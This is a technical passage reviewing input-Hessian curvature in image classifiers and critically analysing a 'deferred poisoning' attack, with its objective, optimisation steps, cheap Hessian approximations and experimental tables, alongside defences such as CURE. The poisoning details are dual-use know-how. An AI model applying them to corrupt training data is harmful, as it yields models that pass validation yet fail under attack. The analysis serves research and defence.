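$$g=J^{\top}(p-e_y),\qquad H=J^{\top}\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}\big)J$$

The chain rule generally adds a term to $H$ containing the second derivatives of the scores, but these are zero here because the scores are locally linear. Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019) derived this formula in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* to study explanations of a network's predictions. They used it to compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors for an ImageNet network in about 4.2 seconds, without storing the full matrix.

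The correct label $y$ appears in the gradient but not in the Hessian, so the curvature is the same whether the prediction is right or wrong. For a direction $v$, the curvature $v^{\top}Hv$ is the variance of the score changes $(Jv)_k$, with each class weighted by its probability. It can't be negative, and it is large when a small step changes the scores of two probable classes by very different amounts.

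The formula also limits the rank of $H$, which is the number of its nonzero eigenvalues. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so $\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}$ times a vector of ones is zero, as Opazo notes. The rank is therefore at most $K-1$ with $K$ classes. For a CIFAR-10 network, $H$ has 3,072 rows and columns but at most 9 nonzero eigenvalues.

The input Hessian of a piecewise-linear network has a zero eigenvalue, so it is singular whether or not anyone poisoned the training data. He and colleagues call the curvature term in their attack "Hessian singularization", but they mean giving the matrix a large condition number, the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest, which is already zero for these networks. A poison can still enlarge the nonzero eigenvalues, and the term rewards the sum of their squares.

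The formula describes the loss only while no hidden unit switches state. When a unit switches, $J$ changes abruptly and the loss bends in a way that $H$ leaves out. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore measured curvature by comparing the gradients at two points a short distance apart, a measure that includes the bends between them.

### Low curvature from high confidence

When the probability of one class approaches 1, every entry of $\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}$ approaches zero, and so does the curvature. A model saturated in this way can have low curvature without being robust.

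Doubling both $w$ and $b$ in the logistic model with norm 40 does not move the decision boundary, because $m=0$ at the same places as before. The confidence rises from 0.99 to about 0.9999, and the top eigenvalue falls from 15.8 to 0.65. The original model with norm 10 has a higher top eigenvalue, 0.99, even though its boundary is four times as far away. Choosing between these two models by lower curvature would therefore select the more fragile one.

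In *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025) multiplied the last-layer weights of trained networks by factors from 0.25 to 50. They measured the loss's curvature with respect to those weights. This curvature contains the matrix $\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}$, where $p$ is the vector of predicted class probabilities. Large factors made the loss nearly flat around clean CIFAR-10 pictures, and a mild PGD attack then raised it very little on many of them. For an example picture at factor 50, the loss stayed almost constant along the attack's path and then rose sharply. Scaling had flattened the loss around the picture, but the flat region was too small to prevent errors.

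In another experiment, they tracked curvature and loss during a PGD attack with a test budget of 8/255. The curvature rose to a sharp peak, which they attribute to the decision boundary, and then fell almost to zero while the loss kept rising. The attack had moved the images into regions where the network assigns high confidence to a wrong answer. Low curvature at an input is therefore not evidence that the model's answer there is correct.

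Saturation also weakens the attacks that researchers use to measure robustness. The gradient of the logistic model contains the factor $1-p$, so doubling the weights of the norm-40 model reduces the gradient's norm from 0.40 to 0.008. FGSM would still work because it uses only the signs of the gradient, but if confidence is so high that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, FGSM has no direction to follow. This is gradient masking, in which attacks fail because the gradient is tiny or misleading, even though adversarial examples exist nearby.

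Small gradients can also reflect real stability. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) points out that small gradients make it harder for PGD to find adversarial examples, but also that, in some settings, no such examples exist if the total variation of the network's function is small enough. A failed gradient attack therefore doesn't show whether adversarial examples are absent or just hard to find.

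### Lowering curvature on purpose

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues provide the main experimental evidence that input curvature affects robustness. They fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 on adversarial examples, which sharply lowered the curvature around test images. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, its accuracy rose from 0.2% to 56.9% under a 20-step PGD attack and from 38.0% to 61.0% under single-step FGSM. PGD was now barely stronger than FGSM because one step along the gradient works about as well as twenty when the loss has little curvature.

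The lower curvature might have been a side effect of adversarial training rather than the reason that it works. To find out, they penalised curvature directly, a method they call CURE. Its target is the sum of the squared eigenvalues of $H$, the same quantity that the deferred poisoning attack tries to raise. In practice they used the change in the gradient over a short step $h$ in FGSM's direction:

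$$L_r=\|\nabla\ell(x+hz)-\nabla\ell(x)\|^2,\qquad z=\frac{\mathrm{sign}(g)}{\|\mathrm{sign}(g)\|}$$

They added this penalty to the usual loss for 20 more passes through the training data. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy on clean test images and under 20-step PGD with a test budget of 8/255. The figures for adversarial training come from Mądry and colleagues.

| Network and pictures | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
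|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, attacked | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet-28-10, attacked | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

CURE gave most of the robustness of adversarial training without training on adversarial examples, but it lowered clean accuracy by 11 to 14 points. To check for gradient masking, the researchers attacked the WideResNet with up to 100 PGD steps, which reduced its accuracy only to 41.1%. They also tried SPSA, an attack that does not need the model's gradient. If small or misleading gradients had been protecting the network, SPSA should have found errors that PGD missed, but accuracy was higher under SPSA, at 44.5%.

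This is good evidence that lowering curvature can make a network more robust, but weaker evidence that raising it makes a network more fragile, which deferred poisoning depends on. The ordinary networks already scored 0.0% under attack, so this test couldn't have shown any harm from additional curvature. Detecting that harm would require testing with smaller perturbations or using a measure such as ρ̂, the relative size of the smallest change that fools the model.

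More recently, Walter and colleagues used curvature alone to derive a distance within which the loss should stay almost constant. They left out the gradient because they reasoned that a trained model sits at a minimum of the loss, where the gradient with respect to the weights is zero. Opazo shows that this reasoning fails because training minimises the average loss over all examples, and the gradients of individual examples can cancel out without any of them being zero.

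His counterexample has three training examples with the same input, $x=1$, two labelled 1 and one labelled 0. The best model gives label 1 a probability of 2/3. Changing the input from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss of an example with label 1 by 0.00232, more than 210 times the curvature formula's upper bound of 0.000011.

Opazo then tested five CIFAR-10 networks on 2,048 pictures, changing the features that enter the last layer in the direction that raises the loss fastest. When the change was 0.1% of the feature vector's length, the gradient term was typically 10.6 times the curvature term. At 1%, the two were about equal. So for very small changes, the gradient accounts for most of the damage, which a measurement of curvature alone would miss.

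Input curvature also affects the stability of attributions, which score how much each pixel contributed to a prediction. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) links a smaller top eigenvalue of the input Hessian, in absolute value, to attributions that vary less under tiny input changes. A model could have stable attributions and still be easy to fool, so this result is not direct evidence about accuracy under attack.

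### Curvature in the inputs and in the weights

Much of the literature on "flat" and "sharp" models concerns the weight Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the model's weights. It describes how the loss bends when the weights change and the picture stays the same. For the logistic model, leaving the offset aside, it is

$$H_w=p(1-p)\,xx^{\top}$$

The norm of $w$ does not appear in the weight Hessian. For an image that both models classify with 99% confidence, the models with norms 10 and 40 have the same weight Hessian, but their input curvatures differ by a factor of 16. In *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, Granziol and Flynn (2025) ran a comparable experiment with a backdoored logistic model for handwritten digits. The poison barely changed the top eigenvalue of the weight Hessian but considerably raised that of the input Hessian.

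Walter and colleagues' measure multiplies the trace of the last-layer weight Hessian by the squared size of the weights, which restores the factor of 16. But Opazo shows that this measure can grow without limit while the model's predictions stay the same, because adding one vector to the last-layer weights of every class raises all scores equally. The input Hessian doesn't change because it depends only on the model's outputs. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) points out that positive and negative eigenvalues of the full weight Hessian can cancel, so a strongly curved loss can have a small trace. This cannot happen with the input Hessian of a piecewise-linear network, which has no negative eigenvalues.

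But input curvature is not always the better guide. In *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries*, Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018) trained the same small network on CIFAR-10 with different batch sizes (the number of images used for each weight update). The table gives their results on test data, including accuracy under FGSM at a test budget of 0.02.

| Batch size | Clean accuracy | Top weight eigenvalue | Top input eigenvalue | Accuracy under FGSM |
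|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 16 | 77.68% | 32.78 | 200.7 | 30.38% |
| 128 | 78.84% | 137.5 | 128.1 | 25.2% |
| 512 | 79.25% | 885.6 | 100.0 | 12.94% |
| 2048 | 77.31% | 3769 | 240.2 | 3.77% |

Clean accuracy hardly changed, while accuracy under attack fell by a factor of eight. Weight curvature rose steadily as robustness fell. Input curvature halved between batch sizes 16 and 512, although the network became much easier to fool. Input curvature at clean images therefore doesn't reliably rank models by robustness, even when they share an architecture and have similar accuracy.

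*Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) also found that weight curvature tracked robustness, with a correlation of 0.85 across its trained models. The paper measured how flat the loss on adversarial examples was as the weights changed, so the measure already included changes to the inputs.

### Sharpness-aware training and sharpness-aware poisoning

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a model to keep its loss low when its weights change slightly. It uses this definition of sharpness:

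$$S_\rho(\theta)=\max_{\|v\|\le\rho}L(\theta+v)-L(\theta)$$

$L$ is the average training loss, $v$ is a change to the weights θ, and ρ is the largest permitted size of $v$. At each step, SAM moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. This resembles adversarial training, except that SAM perturbs the weights instead of the pixels.

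The logistic model shows why SAM does not directly limit input curvature. A weight change of length $\rho$ can shift the margin by at most $\rho\|x\|$, whatever the norm of $w$. An input change of length $r$ can shift it by up to $r\|w\|$, which is four times as much with norm 40 as with norm 10. By SAM's measure, the two models are therefore equally sharp at a picture that both classify with the same confidence. SAM could still improve robustness indirectly, and Walter and colleagues cite studies reporting that it does. Deferred poisoning uses derivatives with respect to inputs, and He and colleagues distinguish it from SAM on the same grounds.

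The sharpness-aware data poisoning attack (SAPA) borrows SAM's search over weights for another purpose. He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, a different group from the one behind deferred poisoning, wanted poisons that keep working when the victim trains with other starting weights, another training algorithm or another architecture. Let $Q$ be a score that is low when the attack succeeds, such as the loss on one chosen picture with the attacker's wrong label. The attacker looks for poisoned examples $D_p$ that solve

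$$\min_{D_p}\;\max_{\|v\|\le\rho}\;Q(\theta^*+v)\quad\text{where}\quad\theta^*\in\arg\min_\theta L(\theta;\,D_{\text{train}}+D_p)$$

The inner search finds the nearby weights at which the poison works worst, and the attacker adjusts the poison to work there too. This is meant to keep the poison effective even if the victim's training ends at somewhat different weights from the attacker's.

He, Xu and colleagues applied this to targeted attacks, backdoors and availability poisons in a method called SAPA. Error-minimising noise is usually made by alternating between training the weights and adjusting the noise. SAPA adds a step between the two, in which the attacker moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss on the poisoned pictures. The method does not reward curvature around inputs or fragility to small input changes. Despite the similar vocabulary, a SAPA poison that lowers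 clean accuracy is still an availability poison, and clean validation pictures can expose it.

The same search has since spread to recommender systems, where attackers create fake user profiles to promote chosen items. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts with an existing attack that increased how often promoted items reached users' top ten by 32% on the model used to design it, but by only 16% to 22% on three other models. The new version changes the weights of the attacker's model within a fixed limit to find where the attack is weakest, then optimises the fake profiles against that altered model. Xie, Yang and colleagues report that this makes several existing attacks transfer better to models the attacker has never seen.

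## How the deferred poisoning attack makes its training images

Deferred poisoning changes only the training images and aims to make ordinary training produce a model that is accurate but fragile. He and colleagues compute the changes using a surrogate, which is a network of the attacker's own. They look for images at which the surrogate's loss is low but strongly curved. The labels stay correct, and no pixel value changes by more than the training budget ε, for which they recommend 3/255.

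### What the attacker knows and controls

The attacker can alter every training image, but does not know the victim model's architecture, weights or outputs and does not interfere with its training. Someone who publishes a dataset for others to download would be in this position.

The version that He and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in 2026 keeps these assumptions but sets them in "machine learning as a service", in which customers pay a company to train or run their models. In its introduction, the attacker trains a road-sign model that passes every test, gains the user's trust and then fails in fog or rain. This contradicts the assumption that the attacker doesn't touch the training. An attacker who controls training is also much more powerful, because they can choose weights that make the model fragile without using poisoned pictures. The algorithm itself doesn't require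 that control, since it produces altered pictures and not a model.

### The objective

He and colleagues combine three terms:

$$\min_{\theta,\,\delta}\;\Big[L(f_\theta(x),y)+L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)-Q(x+\delta)\Big]\quad\text{where}\quad Q=\mathrm{tr}(H^{\top}H),\;\;\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

Here $x$ is a clean picture, $\delta$ is the attacker's change to it, $\theta$ is the surrogate's weights and $H$ is the input Hessian at the poisoned picture. The first term keeps the surrogate accurate on clean pictures. It does not contain $\delta$, so it influences the poison only through the weights. The second term keeps the loss low when the surrogate sees the poisoned picture with its correct label. $Q$ is the sum of the squared singular values of $H$, and subtracting it rewards curvature. CURE, the defence by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, penalises the same quantity, but He and colleagues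 do not cite that work.

No term in the attack's objective compares the poisoned model with one trained on clean data, although the deferred poisoning paper describes the aim as making the two converge to a similar point. The first two terms only require a low loss, which many different sets of weights can achieve.

He et al. stress that their attack lowers the loss on poisoned pictures, whereas earlier attacks typically raise it. Error-maximising poisons teach a network to associate one class's features with another class's label. When a poisoned picture has a low loss, the surrogate still assigns it to its correct class, and training on it does not teach this false association.

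Error-minimising noise also lowers the loss, yet it makes models useless on clean pictures by giving them a shortcut. Without the curvature term, He and colleagues' rule for changing the pictures would be the one that produces error-minimising noise. A low loss on poisoned pictures therefore cannot explain on its own why accuracy should survive. Two other differences may help preserve accuracy. The surrogate also trains on clean pictures, so it has to keep using features that clean pictures contain, and the recommended budget is smaller than the usual 8/255. Neither difference guarantees that accuracy survives, because a victim model trained only on poisoned pictures could still learn a shortcut.

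### Two alternating stages

He and colleagues alternate between solving for the weights and solving for the pictures, rather than solving for both together. Several earlier poisoning attacks use the same approach. All changes δ start at zero, so in the first round the clean and poisoned pictures are identical.

In the model stage, the attacker makes one pass through the training data and adjusts the surrogate's weights to lower its loss on both versions of each picture:

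$$\theta\leftarrow\arg\min_\theta\big[L(f_\theta(x),y)+L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\big]$$

In the picture stage, the attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the changes within the budget:

$$\delta\leftarrow\arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big[L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)-Q(x+\delta)\big]$$

The stages repeat, and at the end the attacker keeps the images and discards the surrogate. He et al. call the surrogate the "victim model", which is confusing because the attacker doesn't know the real victim model. In their main experiments, they used a VGG16 network pretrained on ImageNet as the surrogate, then trained victims with the same and other architectures.

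The full objective includes the curvature term, but the model stage omits it. This makes the surrogate more realistic, since a victim's ordinary training doesn't reward curvature either. It also means that no step trains the network to have a more curved loss. The picture stage holds the network fixed, so it can raise $Q$ only by moving each picture to where the loss already curves more.

For a network built from ReLU units, such as VGG16, the Hessian formula shows where the curvature is high. As long as no unit switches on or off, the curvature depends on the picture only through the predicted probabilities. The exact derivatives that He and colleagues use do not include the effect of such switches. The curvature term therefore tends to move a confidently classified picture towards a less certain prediction, and so towards a decision boundary.

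The logistic model with two classes makes this concrete. There,

$$Q=p^2(1-p)^2\,\|w\|^4$$

where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. $Q$ is largest at $p=\tfrac12$, which is exactly the decision boundary. With a weight norm of 10, moving a picture from 99% confidence to the boundary raises $Q$ from about 1 to 625, while the loss rises only from 0.01 to 0.69. The combined objective therefore favours the boundary, even though its loss term is there to keep the loss low. The poison moves the picture towards the wrong class, as an error-maximising poison would, but stops halfway.

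The budget is large enough to reach the boundary, which is 0.46 away. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 3/255 moves it a Euclidean distance of 0.65. If the weights are spread evenly over the pixels, changing each value by about 2/255 is enough.

### Why the attack targets the largest singular value

He and colleagues justify the curvature term with a bound from convex optimisation. They assume that the loss is strictly convex near the picture, which means that it curves upwards in every direction. For a small change $h$ they then write

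$$g^{\top}h+\frac{\sigma_{\min}(H)}{2}\|h\|^2\;\le\;\ell(x+h)-\ell(x)\;\le\;g^{\top}h+\frac{\sigma_{\max}(H)}{2}\|h\|^2$$

where $g$ is the gradient and $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest singular values of $H$. They conclude that a greater difference between the two values gives the loss more room to vary and makes harmful changes easier to find.

Strict convexity fails for the attacked networks. The input Hessian of a piecewise-linear network has many zero eigenvalues, so the loss doesn't curve in most directions. Within a region where no unit switches, the loss is still convex in the weaker sense that it never curves downwards. The bound holds there with $\sigma_{\min}=0$ if $\sigma_{\max}$ is the highest curvature anywhere on the path from $x$ to $x+h$. Across several regions, the loss can curve downwards. The singular values of $H$ would not show this, because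 $H$ is symmetric and its singular values are therefore the absolute values of its eigenvalues.

An upper limit on the loss also does not show that the loss gets anywhere near it. A better argument for the same conclusion uses a step of length $r$ along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\max}$, in whichever of the two opposite directions makes the gradient term zero or positive. In the quadratic approximation, this step raises the loss by at least $\tfrac12\lambda_{\max}r^2$. So high curvature in one direction makes a model fragile wherever the approximation is good, even if the loss is not convex. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues consider steps along the same eigenvector in the proof of their upper limit on the smallest change that fools a model.

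The condition number, $\sigma_{\max}/\sigma_{\min}$, which the name "Hessian singularization" refers to, is the wrong measure of a model's sensitivity. Suppose a loss has curvatures of 10 and 1 in two directions. Raising both tenfold makes the model far more sensitive but leaves the condition number at 10. Lowering the smaller curvature to 0.1 raises the condition number to 100 but makes the model no more sensitive in its most sensitive direction. Only the largest eigenvalue matters for the argument, and $Q$ does reward large eigenvalues rather than a large ratio.

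### Cheaper substitutes for the largest singular value

The attack does not compute $\sigma_{\max}$ because, according to He and colleagues, that would typically require a singular value decomposition. They replace it with a quantity that bounds it from below:

$$\sigma_{\max}(H)\ge\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{tr}(H^{\top}H)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of pixel values. This says that the largest singular value is at least the root mean square of all of them. With $n=3072$, the inequality looks weak, because it would still hold if $\sigma_{\max}$ were only 1/55 of $\sqrt{Q}$.

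The substitution is better than its justification. For a piecewise-linear network with ten classes, at most nine singular values are nonzero, so

$$\tfrac13\sqrt{Q}\;\le\;\sigma_{\max}\;\le\;\sqrt{Q}$$

If $Q$ grows by more than a factor of nine, the largest singular value has to grow too.

Computing the full Hessian is still slow, taking about 8 seconds for CIFAR-10 pictures on an NVIDIA 3090 Ti graphics card. If that is the time for one picture, one pass through the 50,000 training pictures would take more than four and a half days. He and colleagues attribute the time to $n^2$ backward passes through the network, but $n$ passes are enough, one for each row of the matrix.

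They therefore compute only a Hessian-vector product, $Hv$, for a unit vector $v$, which avoids storing the Hessian. They take the dot product of the gradient and $v$, then differentiate the result. This reduces the time to about 0.008 seconds, and memory grows in proportion to the number of pixel values instead of its square. Poisoning all of CIFAR-10 then takes about four hours, and poisoning Tiny-ImageNet takes about 30 hours.

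The attack now maximises $\|Hv\|^2$ in place of $Q$. He and colleagues call it a "tight lower bound", since $\|Hv\|^2\le Q$ for every unit vector. The two are equal only if $H$ has a single nonzero eigenvalue and $v$ lies along its eigenvector. For a vector drawn at random from all directions, the average is much smaller:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Hv\|^2=\frac{Q}{n}$$

On CIFAR-10, that is 1/3,072 of the full value. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, derive the same identity for the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the class scores with respect to the pixel values. They penalise the Jacobian to make networks more robust.

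A loose estimate can still be useful. If the attacker draws a new random $v$ for every update, the estimate is on average proportional to $Q$, and its gradient is proportional to the gradient of $Q$. Hoffman and colleagues found that using one random vector per picture trained a network to recognize handwritten digits about as well as the exact calculation did. However, they used batches of 100 pictures that all adjusted the same weights, so the random errors largely cancelled within a batch. Each poisoned picture has its own change δ, so its errors can cancel only over successive updates of that picture, and not at all if $v$ stays fixed. He and colleagues call $v$ "arbitrary" and do not state how they choose it.

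CURE also uses one product per picture, but in a direction chosen for its high curvature. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the alignment between the gradient and the top eigenvector in an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, on a scale from 0 to 1. It averaged 0.43, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. When they penalised curvature along the sign of the gradient, their estimate of the full $\|H\|_F$, which equals $\sqrt{Q}$, also fell. These results support using a single well-chosen direction, but give little evidence about an arbitrary one.

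A constant factor of 3,072 matters here because the picture stage subtracts the curvature term from a loss, and the published objective has no coefficient to balance the two. It would not matter if the attack maximised curvature alone. The balance also depends on the units, because measuring pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 makes $Q$ about four billion times smaller.

In the logistic model with norm 10, dividing $Q$ by 3,072 cuts the reward for reaching the boundary from 625 to 0.2. Reaching the boundary also raises the loss by 0.69, which is now more than the reward, so the picture stage would move the picture away from the boundary, toward confident predictions. With norm 40, the reward would still be 52, so the picture stage would move the picture toward the boundary.

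He and colleagues report that the full Hessian and the product gave similarly fragile models. Perhaps their networks were so strongly curved that the curvature term dominated in both cases, as with norm 40. The term may also have done little in either case, and something else caused the fragility. A run without the term would help settle this, but they report none. In the closest comparison, error-minimising noise at the same budget of 3/255 barely reduced robustness. This suggests that the curvature term matters, although the two methods also differ in that the surrogate for error-minimising noise trains without clean pictures.

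### From the surrogate to the victim's model

The attack succeeds only if a network that the attacker never sees becomes fragile after training on the altered pictures. He et al. write that the changes made in the picture stage "will force" the surrogate to have high curvature around each picture after its next update. They do not prove this, and the model stage could instead lower the curvature, because its updates reduce the loss on the poisoned pictures and curvature tends to fall as the surrogate becomes confident about them.

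One way the attack could work is by removing the features that make a model robust. In the earlier example, the two classes differ in a stronger feature and a fainter one. If the surrogate is the norm-10 model, which relies on the stronger feature, the picture stage with the full $Q$ moves every training picture to the surrogate's boundary. The classes then no longer differ in that feature, so a victim who trains on these pictures can separate them only by the fainter one and ends up with the norm-40 model. That model still classifies clean validation pictures perfectly, but its boundary is only a quarter as far from them as the norm-10 model's.

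This would exactly match He and colleagues' description of deferred poisoning, with high curvature as a by-product of relying on a faint feature. But the example covers only one round, and in the next the surrogate also has to use the fainter feature. The picture stage could then remove that feature too, which would leave the victim nothing to learn and ruin its accuracy. It is unknown whether anything similar happens in a deep network.

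The mathematics in the deferred poisoning work relates a fixed function's curvature to changes in its loss, and one measure of curvature to another. It does not cover how training on altered data changes the function. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, proves such a result for a simpler model, kernel ridge regression, which he uses as an exact model of very wide networks. He shows that clustered dirty-label poisons add one large eigenvalue to the trained model's input Hessian. This theorem does not apply to deferred poisoning, which leaves the labels correct.

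The evidence that the poison carries over to other networks is therefore experimental. Victim models with several architectures became less robust after training on images made with the VGG16 surrogate, and He and colleagues take this as confirmation that higher curvature is the cause. They did not measure the input curvature of any victim model. In their most direct look at the loss surface, they added Gaussian noise to one image 1,000 times. The loss mostly changed by up to 2 in the clean model and by up to 8 in the poisoned one. A steeper slope could produce the same spread without any extra curvature.

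## What the deferred poisoning experiments show

Networks trained on He and colleagues' altered images were easier to fool than clean-trained ones in all nine combinations of dataset and architecture in the main experiment. Their accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the clean-trained networks' accuracy on TinyImageNet, but fell by 5 to 14 points on CIFAR-10.

### Accuracy and robustness in nine networks

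He and colleagues used the pretrained VGG16 surrogate to poison CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet and SVHN (photographed house-number digits). They then trained networks in pairs, one on clean pictures and one on poisoned ones, and searched for the smallest change to each validation picture that would fool each network. The table lists the clean-trained network's figure first and the poisoned network's second. Robustness is given as ρ̂, in per cent, and a lower number means a more fragile network.

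| Dataset and network | Accuracy | FGSM robustness | PGD robustness | DeepFool robustness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TinyImageNet, ResNet18 | 72% → 72% | 0.74 → 0.48 | 0.50 → 0.42 | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet50 | 73% → 72% | 0.82 → 0.50 | 0.49 → 0.43 | 0.23 → 0.07 |
| TinyImageNet, DenseNet121 | 74% → 73% | 0.75 → 0.58 | 0.48 → 0.42 | 0.24 → 0.08 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 89% → 75% | 1.86 → 0.58 | 0.94 → 0.50 | 1.19 → 0.32 |
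| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 81% → 76% | 1.62 → 0.79 | 1.01 → 0.57 | 1.24 → 0.39 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 78% → 73% | 2.84 → 1.38 | 1.48 → 0.62 | 1.21 → 0.45 |
| SVHN, VGG16 | 95% → 88% | 3.83 → 1.54 | 1.98 → 0.93 | 5.39 → 1.10 |
| SVHN, ResNet18 | 94% → 89% | 3.33 → 1.78 | 1.73 → 1.03 | 2.57 → 1.24 |
| SVHN, ResNet50 | 92% → 88% | 3.24 → 1.63 | 1.59 → 0.97 | 2.48 → 1.16 |

DeepFool robustness fell by 52% to 80%, and the lower accuracy does not explain the drop. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues define DeepFool as a search for the smallest change to an input that alters a network's prediction, whether or not that prediction was correct, so extra mistakes do not by themselves lower the score. A less accurate network isn't necessarily more fragile either, since the less accurate of their two CIFAR-10 networks was harder to fool.

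The losses on TinyImageNet are large compared with ordinary differences between networks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured DeepFool robustness of 0.27% for CaffeNet and 0.19% for GoogLeNet, both trained on ImageNet, and the three clean TinyImageNet networks in the table lie between 0.23% and 0.28%. The poisoned ones are well below that range, at 0.07% to 0.09%. The comparison is less clear on SVHN, where the clean networks themselves range from 2.48% to 5.39%. Choosing ResNet50 over VGG16 there lowers robustness by about the same proportion as poisoning either ResNet does.

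Poisoning cut PGD robustness by 39% to 58% on CIFAR-10 and SVHN but by only 12% to 16% on TinyImageNet. The disagreement with DeepFool may arise partly because DeepFool measures a perturbation's size by Euclidean distance, while PGD uses the largest change to any single pixel. The PGD search may also have been too coarse. One brightness level out of 255 is 0.39% of the full range, and the poisoned TinyImageNet networks scored 0.42% or 0.43%. If the search moved in whole levels, it could hardly have found a lower value, however fragile the networks were. He and colleagues do not say how finely they searched.

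### The missing training accuracy

The central claim for deferred poisoning is that training and validation accuracy stay close together, but the published tables don't include training accuracy, so the gap is unknown. If both VGG16 networks on CIFAR-10 fitted their own training pictures perfectly, the gap was 11 points for the clean network and 25 for the poisoned one. A 25-point gap is larger than the 18 points of Carlini and Wagner's overfitted network, and would give an engineer who watches the gap reason to look closer. If the poisoned network fitted its training pictures less well, the gap was smaller, but the low training accuracy would also have been a warning sign.

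On TinyImageNet, the equal validation accuracies make an equal gap likely but do not prove it, because a poison can also make the training pictures easier to fit. He and colleagues name a code repository, so someone could rerun the training and record the missing figure.

The paper describes the clean and poisoned networks as almost equally accurate, which is fair for TinyImageNet but not for VGG16 on CIFAR-10, where the error rate more than doubled, from 11% to 25%. Anyone who knows how this network usually performs on CIFAR-10 would notice the difference. An engineer with a new, private dataset would not know what to expect and might accept 75% accuracy as the best the data allow.

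The clean CIFAR-10 networks also had low accuracy. ResNet18 reached 81% and the larger ResNet50 only 78%, whereas Fowl and colleagues' clean-trained ResNet-18 reached 94.56%. This suggests short or poorly tuned training. A victim would probably train better than that, and poisoning might then lower accuracy by more or less than 5 points. Well-trained networks might also differ in how much robustness they have to lose.

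### Transfer to other architectures

The poison also works on networks whose architecture differs from the surrogate's. None of the three TinyImageNet victims shared the surrogate's VGG16 architecture, and each lost about two thirds of its DeepFool robustness. On CIFAR-10, the VGG16 victim lost 73%, ResNet18 69% and ResNet50 63%. He and colleagues call the VGG16 case "white-box", although the surrogate has the same architecture as the victim but not the same final weights.

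The attack was easier to notice when the victim model had the architecture the poison was made for, VGG16. On CIFAR-10, the poison lowered VGG16's accuracy by 14 points and each ResNet's by only 5, while DeepFool robustness fell by nearly the same amount in all of them. On SVHN, accuracy fell by 7 points for VGG16 and 4 or 5 for the ResNets, though VGG16 also lost much more robustness. An attacker who guesses the victim's architecture wrong may therefore lose little effectiveness and be harder to detect.

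TinyImageNet is also a special case because its pictures are a subset of ImageNet, and the surrogate had already trained on all of ImageNet. An attacker with a private dataset would not have a surrogate that had learned from clean copies of the same pictures, and He and colleagues did not test how well the poison works without that advantage. All the victims were convolutional networks, so the experiments provide no evidence about vision transformers, the other common design for image classifiers.

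### Deferred poisoning and error-minimising noise

In another experiment, He and colleagues compared deferred poisoning with error-minimising noise at training budgets of 3/255, 5/255 and 8/255. They fixed the adversary's test budget at 1/255 and measured the networks' accuracy under attack. The table shows accuracy on clean validation pictures, followed by accuracy under FGSM, for two networks trained on CIFAR-10. The researchers left out accuracy under attack where the poison had already ruined the network.

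| Poison and its training budget | VGG16 | ResNet18 |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 89% → 65% | 81% → 60% |
| Error-minimising, 3/255 | 87% → 62% | 77% → 55% |
| Error-minimising, 5/255 | 83% → 49% | 66% → 27% |
| Error-minimising, 8/255 | 27% | 37% |
| Deferred, 3/255 | 75% → 14% | 76% → 24% |
| Deferred, 5/255 | 69% → 17% | 72% → 19% |
| Deferred, 8/255 | 67% → 20% | 70% → 18% |

With a budget of 3/255 for changes to the training pictures, error-minimising noise did almost nothing, while deferred poisoning cut VGG16's accuracy under attack from 65% to 14%. He and colleagues conclude that their attack needs much smaller changes than earlier poisons do. That is right for the damage each attack aims at, but the smaller changes do not make the poisoned network look more normal in validation. At 3/255, deferred poisoning lowered VGG16's clean accuracy by 14 points and error-minimising noise lowered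 it by 2. Deferred poisoning has the advantage in validation only in some comparisons at larger budgets. At 5/255, it left ResNet18 with 72% clean accuracy, compared with 66% for error-minimising noise, but the order was reversed for VGG16. At 8/255, error-minimising noise ruined both networks.

In the middle rows, error-minimising noise at 5/255 lowered VGG16's clean accuracy by 6 points and its accuracy under attack by 16. Of the pictures this network classified correctly, 59% survived FGSM, compared with 73% for the clean-trained network and 19% for the network trained on the deferred poison at 3/255. A poison designed to make data useless can therefore also weaken robustness when it is too faint to achieve that aim, though deferred poisoning weakens robustness much more.

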